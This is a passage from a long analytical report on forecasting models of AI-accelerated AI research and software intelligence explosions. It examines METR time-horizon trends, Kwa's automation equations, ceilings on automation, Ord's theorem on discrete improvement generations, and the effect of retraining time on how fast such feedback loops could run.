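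Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, it moves seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

The claim that the horizon has grown at a constant rate excludes the 10% rule, but the two sides dispute that claim. The assumption of smoothness doesn't exclude the rule, because its curve is smooth until it reaches infinity. If the doubling time has fallen from 7 months to 3.5 while compute grew steadily, the same derivation gives a rising ε. The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, since it assumes that neither human nor AI labour contributes to algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues say so, and offer their forecast only for a world without one.

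Their separate, more informative test compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same and only compute changes. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single constant ε explains 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within the families, or 95% after a correction for how well each model balanced size against data. At their estimate of ε = 0.454, four orders of magnitude of compute produce six doublings of the horizon. A factor of 0.9 would have raised ε by almost 90% over that range, but the measured slope levels off slightly at the top.

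This is evidence against doubling times shrinking at the horizons these models reached. It is weaker evidence about horizons of weeks or years, where Lifland expects the effect to be strongest. Most of the horizons in the test are also estimates from other benchmarks.

### What an infinite horizon would mean

Ord interprets an infinite horizon as meaning only that an AI is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's benchmark. That AI might still be poor at learning on the job or from few examples, and another AI might do the same tasks with far less compute. A singularity in the horizon also needn't speed anything up, because the horizon measures the duration of tasks, not the pace of work.

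Whether "perfect reliability" is the right description depends on how success falls off with length. METR fits an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of success are

(H/L)^k

for a task of length L, where H is the 50% horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic cite METR's finding that the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies k = 0.86. An AI with a 50% horizon of 14 hours, the latest figure when Filan interviewed Lifland, would then have an 80% horizon of just under 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes.

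If k stays fixed, Ord is right. As H goes to infinity, so do the odds of success on a task of any given length. The 50% and 80% horizons also become infinite on the same day, since the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon. The choice of threshold then hardly matters under the 10% rule. Using 50% instead of 80% brings the date for Jurkovic's 1.5 months forward by about four months, compared with ten months if the doubling time is constant. The choice matters far more in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, where the last few doublings fall in the years of slow compute growth.

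But Lifland expects k to fall. He told AXRP that as AI gets better at long tasks, the curve should flatten until length makes little difference, but that this doesn't seem to be happening yet. An AI that succeeded at 70% of tasks whatever their length would be far from perfectly reliable, yet it would have an infinite 50% horizon and no 80% horizon. The choice between 50% and 80% would then decide whether the forecast had a singularity, and the two horizons would no longer be similar measures in Ord's sense. Lifland and Jurkovic treated a change in required reliability as equivalent to a change in required horizon, which is correct only while k is fixed.

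Task length is itself hard to define and measure. Filan pointed out that METR's times come from people who succeeded. If one person in 10,000 can do a task, and does it in an hour, an AI that succeeds 30% of the time falls short of a one-hour horizon even though it outperforms almost everyone. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its updated suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

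The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on easy-to-check software tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, and describes a factor well above 100 as plausible. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which take 19 months at 4.5 months per doubling. Forecasters who use METR's trend but have different kinds of work in mind can therefore disagree by years about when AI can do the work.

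Better measurements of the horizon may come too late to settle the factor. After one year, forecasts using the 10% rule and constant doublings differ by only 20%, while the upper end of METR's range for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate. After two years, the forecasts differ almost fourfold, with 50% horizons of about 50 and 190 hours, but METR's longest tasks take 16 hours. Lifland had hoped to replace the horizon with direct measurements of how much AI speeds up developers, but this is now difficult too because few developers will agree to work without AI for the comparison.

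## What happens as automation nears 100%?

Thomas Kwa's model for METR (2026), which does without the time horizon, forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research tasks. Two equations determine this share, f:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

f/(1−f) = (CS/E)^v

S is the software level, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The first line is the research equation with research effort split into labour and compute. It has no δ because Kwa sets the pace by fixing the growth of S in January 2026. In the second line, f follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. A larger v makes the curve steeper, since going from 50% to 73% automation takes an e^(1/v)-fold rise in effective compute. As in *GATE*, the reference date has no effect.

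The factor 1/(1−f) arises because people do only the tasks that AI can't. When AI can do three quarters of all tasks (f = 0.75), each remaining task gets four times as many people. Using this factor assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and that AI is never slow enough at its own tasks to hold up the rest.

| Input | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Software growth in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
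| f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses. His note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in its introduction but mid-2032 further down. A calculation done for this report, with every input set to the middle of its range, gives early 2033. The calculation also shows how much each step towards 100% adds.

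| Tasks automated | Date | Multiplier on human labour | Multiplier on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | mid-2026 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | early 2029 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 95% | early 2030 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 99% | early 2033 | 100 | 2.6 |
| 99.9% | mid-2037 | 1,000 | 4.3 |

Because α is only 0.21 here, the multiplier on labour has little effect on the pace of research. In this calculation, research output in 2035 is nearly 600 times its 2026 level, within the range of 300 to 3,000 that METR reports. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute accounts for about three quarters of that rise and automation for about a sixth.

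### Can automation alone make progress accelerate?

Suppose L and C stop growing. Once f is close to 1, the factor 1/(1−f) is almost equal to (CS/E)^v, so it grows as S^v. The growth rate of software is then proportional to

S^(αv−β)

and progress accelerates if αv is larger than β.

In the first version of the note, published on 10 February 2026, METR wrote that the S-curve and the absence of research taste made faster-than-exponential growth "impossible without superexponential growth in inputs". Kwa's parameter ranges do rule it out, but the form of the equations doesn't. In his ranges α is at most 0.35 and v at most 0.67, so αv is at most 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. If α were 0.5 and the other two stayed at those extremes, αv would be 0.33, above β, and software would explode. METR revised the note a day later and now attributes the slower growth partly to "certain parameter choices",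 which agrees with this check.

Even within Kwa's ranges, software growth can speed up for a while when inputs grow exponentially. With the other parameters at their midpoints, the software growth rate rises at first whenever β is below about 0.54, mostly because compute is growing fast. If the inputs kept growing at a constant rate, this acceleration would end and software growth would settle at a constant rate too.

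The threshold αv > β also follows from Tadepalli's capability condition, λμ > (1−σ)β. In his model, the share of tasks left to humans shrinks as A^(−μ), and near 100% automation Kwa's S-curve has the same shape, with v in place of μ and α in place of λ. If tasks can't replace one another, σ is zero and the two conditions are identical.

The two models still give different numbers. At σ = 0, the ratio of the two sides is 1.35 with Tadepalli's central data and 0.11 with Kwa's midpoints. The main reason is compute, which Kwa gives 65% to 88% of the weight in research. Tadepalli compares software progress with the growth of research staff alone, and says that his model doesn't cover cases where a shortage of compute for experiments prevents an explosion. The share of tasks left to humans also shrinks about twice as fast in Tadepalli's data.

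Tadepalli needs a further condition on efficiency, which Kwa avoids by assuming that there is always enough AI labour. Tadepalli's formula for dividing up the work implies that 1/(1−f) holds only while AI supplies at least f/(1−f) times as much labour as people do, which is 99 times as much at 99% automation and 999 times at 99.9%. In Kwa's model, AI labour on fixed compute grows as S and the amount required grows as S^v. Since v is below 1 throughout his range, AI labour continues to exceed the required amount and the assumption is consistent. If v were above 1, AI labour would eventually drop below that amount and 1/(1−f) would overstate research.

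The assumption that tasks can't substitute for one another is weaker. The AI Futures Model allows slight substitution between coding tasks, with a median ρ of −2, or σ = 1/3. Dividing αv by 1−σ raises its maximum from 0.23 to 0.35, just above the lowest β. Kwa's ranges would then no longer rule out an explosion, though only a very small part of them would produce one.

Kwa (2026) provides some evidence against setting σ to zero. It starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Even infinitely fast coding could then only double the output of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. An eightfold rise therefore requires some substitution. Kwa estimates that σ is at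 least 0.5, assuming that AI has made coding less than 23 times as fast and that staff still spend over 17% of their time on it. This estimate is for substitution between coding and all other work, not among all research tasks.

### A ceiling of 105%

Epoch AI assumes in *GATE* that any task becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation. An S-curve that levels off at 100% never reaches 100%. The AI Futures Model has to produce a date for the full automation of coding, so by default its S-curve levels off at 105% and crosses 100% on the way. Automation of 105% has no meaning, and Kwa calls the number "somewhat arbitrary" in the revised note.

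If the ceiling is c, then f reaches 1 when (CS/E)^v = 1/(c−1). The distance from the middle of the curve to that point, in natural logarithms of effective compute, is therefore (ln 20)/v for a ceiling of 105%, (ln 100)/v for 101%, and (ln 1000)/v for 100.1%. The following table is an illustration, not output from either model. It assumes that v = 0.4 and that effective compute grows 13-fold every year, the product of Kwa's initial growth rates for software and compute.

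| Ceiling | Years from the middle of the curve to 90% | To 99% | To 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2.4 | never | never |
| 100% | 2.1 | 4.5 | never |
| 100.1% | 2.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 101% | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 105% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Data from a period when AI does about 40% of the work can't distinguish between these ceilings. The choice of ceiling changes the date of 90% automation by about eight months, but it determines whether full automation comes in three years, seven years or never.

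The AI Futures Model uses its curve differently. As one of its developers explains in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the time horizon sets the effective compute that automated coding requires. The developers then fit the S-curve through today's estimated effect of AI on coding and 100% automation at that requirement. The ceiling therefore changes only how automation rises between those two points, not the requirement itself.

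In that setting, a lower ceiling has the opposite effect. Suppose AI can do 44% of coding tasks today. Halfway to the requirement, on a logarithmic scale, it can do 83% of them if the ceiling is 105%, 91% if it is 101% and 97% if it is 100.1%. Coding then speeds up earlier, which should bring the date of full automation slightly forward, although the shortage of compute for experiments limits the gain. In summarizing the model's sensitivity analysis, Kwa lists how fast horizon doublings shrink, the present doubling time and the required horizon as inputs that strongly affect the date, but not the ceiling.

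The 105% is therefore probably a minor choice in the AI Futures Model, but copying it into Kwa's model would be a serious mistake. His factor 1/(1−f) would become infinite at a finite level of effective compute, and the model would produce a software singularity because of a division by zero. The AI Futures Model avoids this because its AI works at a limited speed on each automated task, so coding labour stays finite even when every task is automated. A model that drops Kwa's assumption that automation stays below 100% must also drop his assumption that AI labour is never the bottleneck.

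### How much can AI do today?

Eli Lifland replied to Kwa that the model seemed to give an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output, and said he had no well-considered probabilities. One cause of the high probability is that Kwa's simulations vary the inputs but always use an S-curve that approaches 100%. As the table of ceilings shows, automation never reaches 99% if the ceiling is 98%. Kwa thought the main remaining uncertainty was whether later automation would be as easy as the automation seen so far.

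Lifland also doubted that measurements of uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' work, would give much narrower forecasts than the time horizon does. Kwa had argued that uplift measurements might already rule out the latest dates. He used the AI Futures Project website's figure for the start of 2026, an uplift of 1.6, which corresponds to f = 37.5%, and assumed f was at most 20% a year earlier. On these figures, the odds f/(1−f) rose at least 2.4-fold in a year.

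Lifland answered that the website was out of date and the figure should be 1.8. If the odds keep rising at the same yearly rate, this small correction cuts the wait for 95% automation from 3.9 years to 2.7. Also replacing 20% with 10% for the start of 2025 cuts it to 1.6. These calculations are not from the exchange, but they support Lifland's complaint that there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend. After talking in person, he and Kwa agreed that using uplift directly could plausibly be the better method by the end of 2026.

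Developers' reluctance to work without AI also biases controlled trials. In a February update on its trial, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the one it measured.

Kwa's July estimate needs no trial because it uses Anthropic's code. If coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or 2.83, times as productive. This multiplier barely depends on the choice of function and stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any σ from 0.5 to 2. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the multiplier falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

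The data are less reliable than the algebra. AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, and a mid-range correction for this would lower Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, or write it because working with AI is fun. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

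Anyone who puts the 2.5 into Kwa's February model also has to convert it, because the July figure is a serial uplift, as if each researcher worked 2.5 times as fast, while the factor 1/(1−f) is a parallel uplift, as if there were more researchers. The AI Futures Model treats serial uplift as roughly the square root of parallel uplift, so a serial 2.5 corresponds to a parallel 6.25, or f = 84%. Without the conversion, f would be 60%, and a units check wouldn't catch the mistake because both uplifts are dimensionless. In the calculation with midpoint inputs, starting from 84% in the second quarter of 2026 moves the date of 99% automation from early 2033 to about 2030, while starting from 60% moves it only to about 2032.

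The square root is consistent with Kwa's parameters. In July he cited Greenblatt's estimate that the pace of research rises with the 0.55th power of serial uplift. Taking the square root turns this into the 0.275th power of parallel uplift, which falls within Kwa's range for α of about 0.10 to 0.35. The dates of 2030 and 2032 are still only illustrations, because they come from applying a disputed estimate for one company to the whole model.

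### Choosing a milestone

Full automation is a poor milestone for models in which f approaches 100% but never reaches it. Tadepalli's condition for an explosion depends instead on how fast the human share is shrinking. He considers this rate much easier to measure than whether research is fully automated.

Such models give a date for reaching 99% automation, but confirming it would require somebody to measure the last 1%. Tadepalli notes that no comprehensive list of AI research tasks exists. The closest attempt he cites is a catalogue that divides Anthropic's research into 378 categories, weighted by staff time, and the company has published only aggregate results from it. If the categories had equal weight, 1% would be fewer than four of them. Wrongly counting four as automated would turn a true 98% into 99% and double the apparent multiplier on human labour. The same error near 90% would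 raise the multiplier by about a tenth.

The list of tasks also has to stay fixed. Kwa's colleagues at METR now use AI for work they wouldn't do by hand, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Adding such tasks to the list raises f even if research gets no faster. Modelers can avoid this by weighting each task by the time people spent on it before they had AI.

For forecasts of the pace of research, 90% is the better threshold because its date depends little on the ceiling and it is near the point where AI doubles a company's pace of research. Greenblatt estimates that this doubling happens when serial uplift reaches about 3.5, and Kwa thinks that much uplift basically requires more than 90% of coding to be automated. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its own acceleration was well short of a doubling. The doubling doesn't include the effect of growth in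 compute, so a company could be progressing much faster before reaching it. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold in two years while uplift reaches 3.5, and research runs 5.1 times as fast.

A milestone can also be defined without counting tasks. The AI Futures Project calls an AI an Automated Coder if a company could replace all its human coders with it, use up to 5% of its compute to run it, and progress as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. Under this definition, great speed on most tasks can make up for slowness on a few. Nobody is likely to run this experiment, so the date an AI reaches the milestone would still have to be estimated.

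Full automation does matter for whether research can continue without people. In Kwa's equations, a company with no human researchers (L = 0) makes no progress at 99.9% automation, because the remaining 0.1% of tasks never get done. Forethought's simulation replaces every human researcher at the start, so it needs AI that can do all of the tasks, even if automating the last 0.1% adds little to the pace while people can still do those tasks.

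## Can the feedback loop be treated as instantaneous?

Even an AI that can do every research task gains nothing from a better algorithm until somebody has built it into a working system. The generation time is the time this feedback loop takes to get from one AI system to the improved successor it helps to build. Ord borrowed the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The research equation in effect sets the generation time to zero, because today's rate of progress depends on today's software level. This is harmless when the loop is fast. For example, a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker produces feedback in steps of about a tenth of a second, which listeners rarely notice.

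A feedback loop can be treated as instantaneous, and the smooth equation is safe, when the growth rate multiplied by the generation time is far below 1. This product is dimensionless. For a bank that pays 5% a year and compounds daily, it is 0.00014. Software that improves fivefold a year, Kwa's figure for January 2026, has a growth rate of ln 5, or 1.61 per year. With six months per generation, the product is 0.80, so software improves by a factor of 2.2 before any of the improvement reaches the AI that does the research.

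This number still depends on how software is measured, since A² grows twice as fast as A. Multiplying it by λη removes that dependence, because λη times the growth rate of A is the growth rate of AI's contribution to research, however software is measured. With λ = 0.7 and η = 1, the result is 0.56, which isn't small either.

### Why fixed steps never reach infinity

Ord begins with a smooth equation, dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb from A₀ to infinity takes

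t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f stays positive as A increases and this total is finite, A has a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It holds when f is a power of A with any exponent above 1, but not when f is A log A, even though A then grows faster than exponentially.

He then replaces the smooth curve with separate rounds of improvement:

A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)

If every round takes the same time, no choice of f can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. With f(A) = A² and a start of 2, the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3.3 million and 11 trillion. The smooth equation with the same f and start reaches infinity halfway through the first round. Ord notes that a smooth equation can't produce a singularity either if progress depends on the software level a fixed number of months earlier.

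Rounds that get shorter can change this. In Solomonoff's 1985 example, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord's theorem states the general rule. A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total (the Zeno condition).
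- The gains in A add up to infinity (the boundlessness condition).

If the rounds take a finite total time and the gains in A have an unlimited sum, A passes every level before that time runs out. Both conditions are needed, because only finitely many rounds finish before any date if the total time is infinite, and A stays below a ceiling if the sum of the gains is finite. The gains can shrink from round to round as long as their sum is unlimited.

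The next table, which is not from Ord's paper, starts each sequence with a generation of six months.

| Generation times | Time for 10 generations | For 1,000 | For infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | 5 years | 500 years | never |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5, … months (6/n) | 1.5 years | 3.7 years | never |
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 3.3 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Each half as long as the last | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

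The 6/n sequence never produces a singularity and the 10% sequence does, but the 6/n sequence completes 1,000 generations sooner. Ord gives a more extreme comparison. In one system, the generation time shrinks as 1/n and each round multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and round n adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. But if both start at A = 1 with a six-month generation, after about a year the first has passed 2^2048 and the second has reached 3.1. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to which system would be more dangerous in practice.

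### Why doubling time is not enough

Forecasters usually track the doubling time, which is the generation time divided by the number of doublings in that generation. It can't replace the generation time in Ord's test. Suppose every generation takes six months, and A doubles once in the first, twice in the second, four times in the third, eight times in the fourth and so on. There is no singularity, because the generations never get shorter. But the doubling times fall from 6 months to 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and adding them up gives 12 months, which would wrongly imply a singularity after one year. The sum counts each doubling time only once, even though A doubles eight times in the fourth generation, for example.

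### Six-month steps in numbers

Suppose software follows

dA/dt = g₀ A^1.2

with A = 1 at the start and g₀ = ln 5 per year. The formula for the singularity date gives 3.1 years. The simplest stepped version adds half a year of progress at the pace set by the software level at the start of each generation:

A_{n+1} = A_n + ½ g₀ A_n^1.2

Another version holds the growth rate fixed during a generation, so that growth compounds within it:

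A_{n+1} = A_n × exp(½ g₀ A_n^0.2)

| Years | Smooth equation | Steps with compounding | Simple steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 174 | 76 | 15 |
| 3 | 21 million | 8,400 | 97 |
| 4 | already infinite | 560 billion | 1,000 |

After three years the two stepped versions differ by a factor of 87, although their generation times are identical. The research equation explains why. If research effort stays at its starting level throughout a generation while software improves, then

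A_{n+1}^β = A_n^β + ½ β g₀ A_n^λ

The simple steps correspond to λ = 1.2 and β = 1, and the steps with compounding correspond to λ = 0.2 and β close to zero. With fixed compute, the smooth equation is the same for both because it contains the exponents only as the difference λ − β, which is 0.2 in each case, but a stepped model needs both values.

The result also depends on what "fivefold a year" describes. It could be the growth rate at the first instant or growth measured over a whole generation. In the second case, the first step should multiply software by √5, or about 2.24. The next table gives the software level after three years for both readings.

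| λ | β | Starting growth rate of ln 5 per year | First step of √5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 97 | 770 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 140 | 970 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 330 | 1,550 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 8,400 | 8,400 |

The top row needs a λ above 1 and the bottom row assumes that improvements never get harder to find, so the middle rows are more realistic. All of these results are thousands of times lower than the smooth curve, but a modeller who reports one of them has to state the step's length and how it was calibrated.

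Shortening the generations only slowly closes the gap between the stepped model and the smooth equation. With compounding, the level after three years is 50,000 for three-month generations and 650,000 for one-month generations. The smooth equation still gives 32 times the one-month figure, even though the growth rate times the generation time is only 0.13 at the start. That product reaches 3.9 after three years because the growth rate on the smooth curve rises 29-fold. Modellers therefore need to check the product at the end of a forecast as well as at the beginning. As a rule of thumb, a smooth curve stops being a good guide once its singularity is only a few generations away.

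### How short can a generation get?

In Ord's examples, a loop takes decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, months for better training methods, and seconds for better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps). He suggests governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

Training is probably the main constraint on software. Chan and colleagues say that current training runs take three months or more and that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes could limit progress. Epoch AI found in 2025, using data on 38 models, that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected runs to stop getting longer around 2027, at about nine months, because a company that waits to start a run can use better chips and algorithms.

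A short calculation reproduces this limit. If chips and algorithms together improve at a rate g, a run of length T that must finish by a given date produces effective compute proportional to T × e^(−gT). This is largest when T = 1/g, where growth rate times training time equals 1. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 per year and hardware by a factor of 1.35, so g is 1.40 per year and 1/g is 8.6 months, which matches its published figure. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the limit would fall to about one month. Companies would then have a reason to shorten their runs, but they might not be able to keep doing so.

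Releases can come much closer together than nine months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) estimates that capability rose as much in those two months as it previously had in about six. But the interval between releases isn't the generation time, because a company can develop several models at once, each of which may take longer to build than the interval suggests, and can use a model in its own research before releasing it.

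### Retraining from scratch

Tom Davidson estimates how much training time slows the feedback loop in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from a rough guess that software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which is also true of the A^1.2 example. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company can halve training time by using one extra doubling of training efficiency to finish sooner instead of training a better model. The pace then doubles every six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the example, this would move the singularity from 3.1 to 3.7 years. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining would raise the requirement from one doubling to two, so retraining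 slows the most extreme scenarios most.

This argument assumes that companies have already shortened training as progress sped up. Davidson's spreadsheet models the case in which they haven't, and a training run still takes 100 days when research is suddenly automated. Software initially doubles about once a month. Half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually retraining the AI. The table gives the months until software becomes infinite. The values of r assume λ = 1 and are not in Forethought's note.

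| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | r | No retraining | 30-day initial run | 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training gets shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining are large. He calls the work a rough research note. He writes that effective training compute grows 100-fold in the first 200 days, but the accompanying figures show an increase from 10^29 to 1.3 × 10^30 operations, which is 13-fold.

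Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The model can't be used to test this objection, because it still reaches infinity. Its training never stops, and each better algorithm immediately makes the next training operation more valuable, so there are no separate generations. The argument about the sixth doubling similarly assumes that training time can keep halving forever.

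A minimum generation time would change the later part of the curve. Suppose each generation multiplies software by √5, the first takes six months, and each one after that is 15% shorter. The generation times add up to about 3.3 years, so there is a singularity. If no generation can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after 11 generations, at 2.8 years, when software is about 7,000 times its starting level. Software then grows exponentially, by a factor of √5 a month or about 15,600 a year, until some other limit slows it. Ord describes the same sequence: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as generations get shorter, faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

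### Improvements that take effect at once

Many improvements don't need a new training run. Davidson lists better prompting, better tool use, cheaper ways of running a finished model, and perhaps fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues think companies can put improved systems back to work on research almost immediately, and could keep improving the same model after its main training, though they say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. For example, an AI that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffolding still runs on the same model.

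A calculation not taken from any of these papers shows how much the fast loop would have to contribute. Suppose a fixed share of software progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, takes effect immediately and the rest waits for the next training run. Between runs, only the immediate share raises research effort, so progress accelerates without retraining only if that share exceeds 1/r, or about 71% for r = 1.4. A smaller share still speeds up research between runs but can't sustain an acceleration alone.

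Modellers can also reply that they never expected infinity. Davidson says capabilities would reach some other limit first, and he and Eth warn in their Forethought report that they treat growth as continuous when it should really come in small steps. Chan and colleagues say that such models break down in the limit, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. For these modellers, Ord's theorem is a reason to distrust the singularity date, which they already didn't take literally.

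### The early acceleration

Discrete steps affect the early part of an explosion much less than the end. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, a tenfold speed-up takes 17 months. If progress comes in three-month generations, with research effort fixed during each, it takes about 27 months. That delay is substantial, but a tenfold acceleration in just over two years would still be extraordinary. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

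Davidson and Houlden's simulation is more vulnerable to error from treating feedback as instantaneous. Software doubles every 11 days at the start, so growth rate times generation time would be 5.5 for a three-month training run. A slow loop shouldn't affect the one-year results much, since they barely depend on feedback. But the simulation also gives a 41% probability of three years of progress within four months. If most improvements have to wait for three-month training runs, the 21% calculated for a constant speed is a better estimate.

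The acceleration may already have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (reported in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

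*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) states that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. A year can fit two six-month generations or six two-month generations. In the A^1.2 example, six-month generations reduce first-year growth from 7.0-fold to between 3.4-fold and 5.8-fold. A reduction of that size could push back the predicted date without refuting the forecast. But if most of the growth must come in the last few weeks of the year, improvements would have to feed back within days.
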